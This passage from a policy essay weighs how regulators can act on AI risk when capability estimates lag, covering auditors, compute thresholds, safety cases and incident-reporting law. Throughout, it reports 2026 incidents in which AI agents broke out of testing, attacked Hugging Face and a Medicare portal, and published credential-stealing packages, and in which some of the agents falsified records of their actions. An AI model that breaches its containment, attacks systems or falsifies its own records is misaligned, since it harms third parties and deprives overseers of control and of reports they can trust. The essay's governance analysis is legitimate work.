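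Regulators and service agencies also have to pass information back to the testers. When OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the agency running it knew about the break-in for more than a week before Australia's AI Safety Institute did.

### Who should pay the auditors?

The signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire independent auditors. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has suggested that these auditors could report to each company's board, while the government could still check compliance and take enforcement action (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*).

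Private auditors have some advantages over an agency with a $10 million budget. They can offer higher pay and bring in specialists for a single job. A company may also show them internal systems that it wouldn't show to a government, as Anthropic has done with METR.

The company usually chooses its auditor and can choose a different one next year. This can affect the results even if auditors are honest. If they disagree about how strict to be, companies will tend to prefer the ones whose methods they find reasonable, and strict auditors will get less work.

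A government could instead collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an independent standards body modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Stockbrokers fund FINRA through fees, but no firm can pick its own inspector. The largest AI developers might still have a lot of influence over such a body, because they are few and would pay most of the fees. The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists favours avoid that problem by using public money.

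Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked in an interview with the Associated Press what role is left for government testers if companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is to check the auditors' work. Suppose auditors complete 12 reviews in a year and wrongly approve three models. If government testers repeat four of the reviews, chosen at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the bad ones is

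$$1 - \frac{\binom{9}{4}}{\binom{12}{4}} = 1 - \frac{126}{495} \approx 75\%$$

Even a small agency could review four audits a year, and the auditors wouldn't know in advance which ones it would choose. But the testers would need the same access to the company as the auditor had, and enough skill to spot the auditor's mistake. They would also need to see the original audit, which they might not if it went only to the company's board. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance with the accord.

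## Can regulators act well without a current estimate?

Officials will often have to decide with old or incomplete evidence, even if better-funded testers and independent auditors shorten the assessment lag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

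People disagree about whether it is worse for governments to act too early or too late. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, fears early action. Its *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that government licensing could become a "competitive moat" around today's leading developers. Winter and Bullock worry more about waiting. Their essay on AI governance, *Radical Optionality*, argues that competent institutions take a long time to build, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late.

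Regulators can act in several ways without first measuring the best models. They still need some knowledge of what the models can do, though often much less than a current time horizon estimate would give them.

### Training compute as a substitute

Regulators can base rules on something easier to measure than capability, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer then has to assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents.

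A common approximation for training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, puts the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. With that much text, a model that uses all its parameters for every token crosses the EU's threshold at about 110 billion parameters.

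Compute was a sensible choice. A developer can calculate it before training starts, so no testing is needed. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. Small companies could ignore the rule. Caputo also points to scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as compute and data increase. When most progress came from bigger training runs, an official who knew the size of a run could roughly guess how strong the model would be.

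The threshold is now a much worse guide. GPT-4, released in 2023, is above it, and so are many later models, including some far weaker than today's best. Compute also ranks models less reliably than it used to. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an older and generally weaker model.

Much of the recent improvement has come from further training after the initial run and from letting models work longer on each problem. The Act counts "cumulative" training compute, which may well include the later training but excludes the compute a model uses when it runs. A bigger token budget raised UK AISI's estimate of the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks sevenfold, with no change in training compute.

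The European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk by its own decision, whatever its size. But the AI Office has to find out that a small model is dangerous before the Commission can use that power on it. Caputo expected the compute threshold to carry more weight than a presumption should, because it gives an office with limited staff a definite answer. The threshold is still a reasonable way to decide which developers must answer questions, though it is poor at identifying which models to worry about.

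### Planning with a margin

Officials could instead take an old measurement and project it forward. Suppose a finding is six months old, a new rule will take twelve months to come into force, and time horizons double every four months. The finding will be 18 months old when the rule starts to apply, so officials should plan for a time horizon longer than the measured one by a factor of

$$2^{18/4} \approx 23$$

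A measured horizon of two hours becomes about 45 hours.

Most of that margin comes from the time it takes to make the rule. The six months since the finding account for a factor of 2.8, and the twelve months of rule-making account for a factor of 8. Even with a finding made today, officials would have to plan for models with eight times the measured horizon. If they kept the old finding but made the rule in three months, the margin would shrink to a factor of about 5.

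Officials may reasonably distrust the factor of 23, because it would be 6 with a seven-month doubling time and 71 with METR's 89-day estimate. The starting measurement may also be badly wrong. Barnett and Thiergart point out that forecasters would have to monitor everything that improves models, including changes in design and data quality, and that they have no track record to show that their forecasts work. They may not have many more generations of models in which to build one before the models become dangerous. A company facing a restriction could also fairly object that the government was regulating a model that didn't exist yet.

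The margin is more useful for checking whether the uncertainty affects the decision. An attack like UK AISI's "The Last Ones" needs 20 hours of expert work. If the measured horizon is two hours, the slowest of the three rates raises it to 12 hours and the fastest to more than 140, so whether officials expect AI to be capable of the attack depends on which rate they believe. If the measured horizon is ten hours, even the slowest rate raises it to 59. The comparison is rough, because a time horizon is an average over many tasks, but in the second case officials can prepare for the attack without first agreeing on a rate.

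Because rule-making is slow, Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare in advance by hiring experts, securing powers to collect information, and writing definitions that an agency can update without new legislation. They think this would cost taxpayers money but put only negligible burdens on companies. That is probably true of hiring, but less so of mandatory testing before release, which they also propose.

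One risk of flexible powers is that regulators may act before comparing a model with others. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, it already had the authority to act within a day, and it did so apparently without checking whether other models could do the same things. Acting quickly helps only if someone in the government can make that comparison.

### Making developers prove safety

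Some policies described in the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. Developers can do this with a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain already have to write them. Safety cases are attractive to an AI regulator because the developer, which has the model, the logs and the staff, does most of the work of assessing safety.

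How much the regulator still needs to know depends on what the developer argues. If the developer argues that its model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, the regulator has to judge the assumptions about threats, test tasks and elicitation that Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state. A regulator that doesn't know how token budgets affect test results might accept a test capped at 2.5 million tokens as evidence about a model that customers can run with 50 million.

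The developer might argue instead that its controls would hold even if the model tried to get around them. An inspector can judge this argument with less knowledge of the model. Before July 2026, an inspector who didn't know the time horizon of OpenAI's test agents could still have asked how the company kept them off the internet and away from one another. But how strong a barrier needs to be depends on what it has to contain, and an inspector who had last year's agents in mind might have approved a barrier that this year's agents could get through.

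A developer may also promise to stop if it sees early signs of a dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that this works only if a model can't acquire the dangerous ability without first acquiring the milder one that serves as a warning. They accept that a model will probably learn simple programming before it can write code with a hidden back door, but they don't think anyone can currently prove that the milder ability always comes first.

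Safety cases reduce the testing a regulator has to do, because it can reject an argument after finding one bad step, whereas measuring a model takes a full set of tests. The regulator still needs people who can spot the bad step, and results from other models to compare with the developer's. Writing a case good enough to satisfy those people would also be expensive, which again raises AEI's concern about protecting the largest companies.

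### Reporting incidents

Regulators can respond to a break-in that has already happened without an estimate of capability, but only if they hear about it. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California and New York have since passed their own laws.

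The incidents of 2026 exposed gaps in these rules. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report "serious incidents". It defines these as incidents that cause death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular use and never adapted it when they added rules for general-purpose models. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in at Hugging Face.

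The Commission's non-binding guidelines say that serious cybersecurity breaches count too. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of code for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. It hasn't said whether it reported the Medicare break-in in Australia.

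Another gap is that the Act may not cover unreleased models, since its coverage is clear only for models on the EU market. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and the Act applied more clearly to the incident because OpenAI released that model on 9 July, during the attack. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to tell anyone in Europe.

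California's threshold for reporting is even higher. A developer must report stolen model parameters or a loss of control only if someone is injured or dies as a result. It must report harm from a catastrophic risk only if the harm involves 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Finally, it must report a model that deceives it to get around controls, but only if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". To apply that last test, the developer has to estimate how much the risk has increased, which is hard to do accurately.

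The Institute for Law & AI wants California to base incident reporting on observable events, such as a model getting past its developer's controls or autonomously attacking a computer system, whether or not harm follows. It would also require developers to report near misses and to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they can't avoid the duty by not looking. These changes seem right for a regulator whose capability estimates lag, because people can agree that an agent left its test environment even when they disagree about its time horizon.

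The institute would also apply the duty to developers instead of to particular models. California's law covers only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and public data don't show whether OpenAI's internal model was above that limit.

Counts of incidents are a poor measure of danger. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or worrying behaviour when it announced a new system for disclosing them, according to The Indian Express's *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. The rise in known cases may reflect more disclosure as much as any change in the models. If regulators punish companies that report many incidents, companies will report fewer. Aviation regulators address this problem by protecting people who report, and the institute suggests that the AI Office could adopt a milder form of that protection.

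Officials can also decide in advance which behaviours should worry them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* uses a scale with five warning levels, starting at Level 0 for normal conditions. It puts the 2026 incidents at Level 2, based on evidence that includes deception and agents acquiring resources without permission. A scale like this could make it harder to explain away a bad sign afterwards, but it still depends on the developer noticing the behaviour and reporting it.

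### Does the frontier matter that much?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think policymakers pay too much attention to the best models. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a new ability does little good or harm until people build products with it and organisations change how they work. This process has usually taken decades. Electric generators had been around for nearly 40 years before factories saw large productivity gains, because owners had to redesign the whole factory to benefit.

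Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, which gives medical regulators time to catch up, however fast frontier AI advances.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up from May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that criminals don't have to redesign a factory before they can use AI. Their answer to misuse is resilience, or society's ability to withstand an attack and recover from it. A model can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster when either asks for a persuasive email, so they would put most of the defences elsewhere, in email filters, faster software repairs and checks on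 orders for synthetic biology. They argue that restricting a model gains a few months at most before open-weight models catch up, while better defences work no matter who has the model.

Resilience is the best argument that regulators can act well without a current estimate. A hospital that has repaired its software is safer even if the official time horizon is wrong by a factor of ten. There is also a precedent in automated tools for finding software flaws, which have outperformed people for years and which anyone can download, yet which came to be used mainly for defense. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have neglected resilience, because it takes money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order.

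The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the premises that advanced AI will spread slowly and that governments can give risks low priority by calling them speculative.

The incidents of 2026 are a harder test of the argument than the critics' predictions. The original essay held that risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it, but two of the incidents did not depend on customers adopting AI. OpenAI was still evaluating the agents that attacked Hugging Face, as Kahn (2026) described in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, and the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was in internal use.

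Narayanan and Kapoor had also expected that AI systems would have to perform well in less important settings before anyone trusted them with consequential work. A system that behaved badly would fail there, and its developer would redesign it. The agents behaved badly in an internal test, which is about as unimportant a setting as a company can offer, but they harmed another company before anyone stopped them.

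Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied in September with an essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and trusted companies too much to take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly models could improve in one field, such as hacking, while remaining weak in others.

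They still defend much of the original argument. They say known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, so companies should be liable for what their agents do, and standards should cover how companies are run. They also think the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm.

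A regulator can require companies to isolate test agents and keep reliable logs without knowing how capable the agents are, although these requirements will have to become stricter as the agents improve. A court can likewise ask whether OpenAI took reasonable care. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, go further, arguing that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour rather than management's decisions risk supplying the company with a defence.

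The continuity hypothesis is less certain, because outsiders know only about the incidents someone noticed. The RubyGems attack happened in May, but details became public only in September. OpenAI took eight weeks to find the Medicare break-in, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified records of what they had done. If later agents hid their actions better, the public record might look reassuring for a while.

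Resilience also requires some knowledge of what frontier AI can do. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest against specific risks, and they now consider cyberattacks an urgent one because of what agents have recently become able to do. Officials who follow that advice can tolerate an estimate of agents' time horizon that is several times too short, since hospitals need to repair their software either way. They would be in much more trouble if the next sudden improvement came in biology and nobody had been testing for it.
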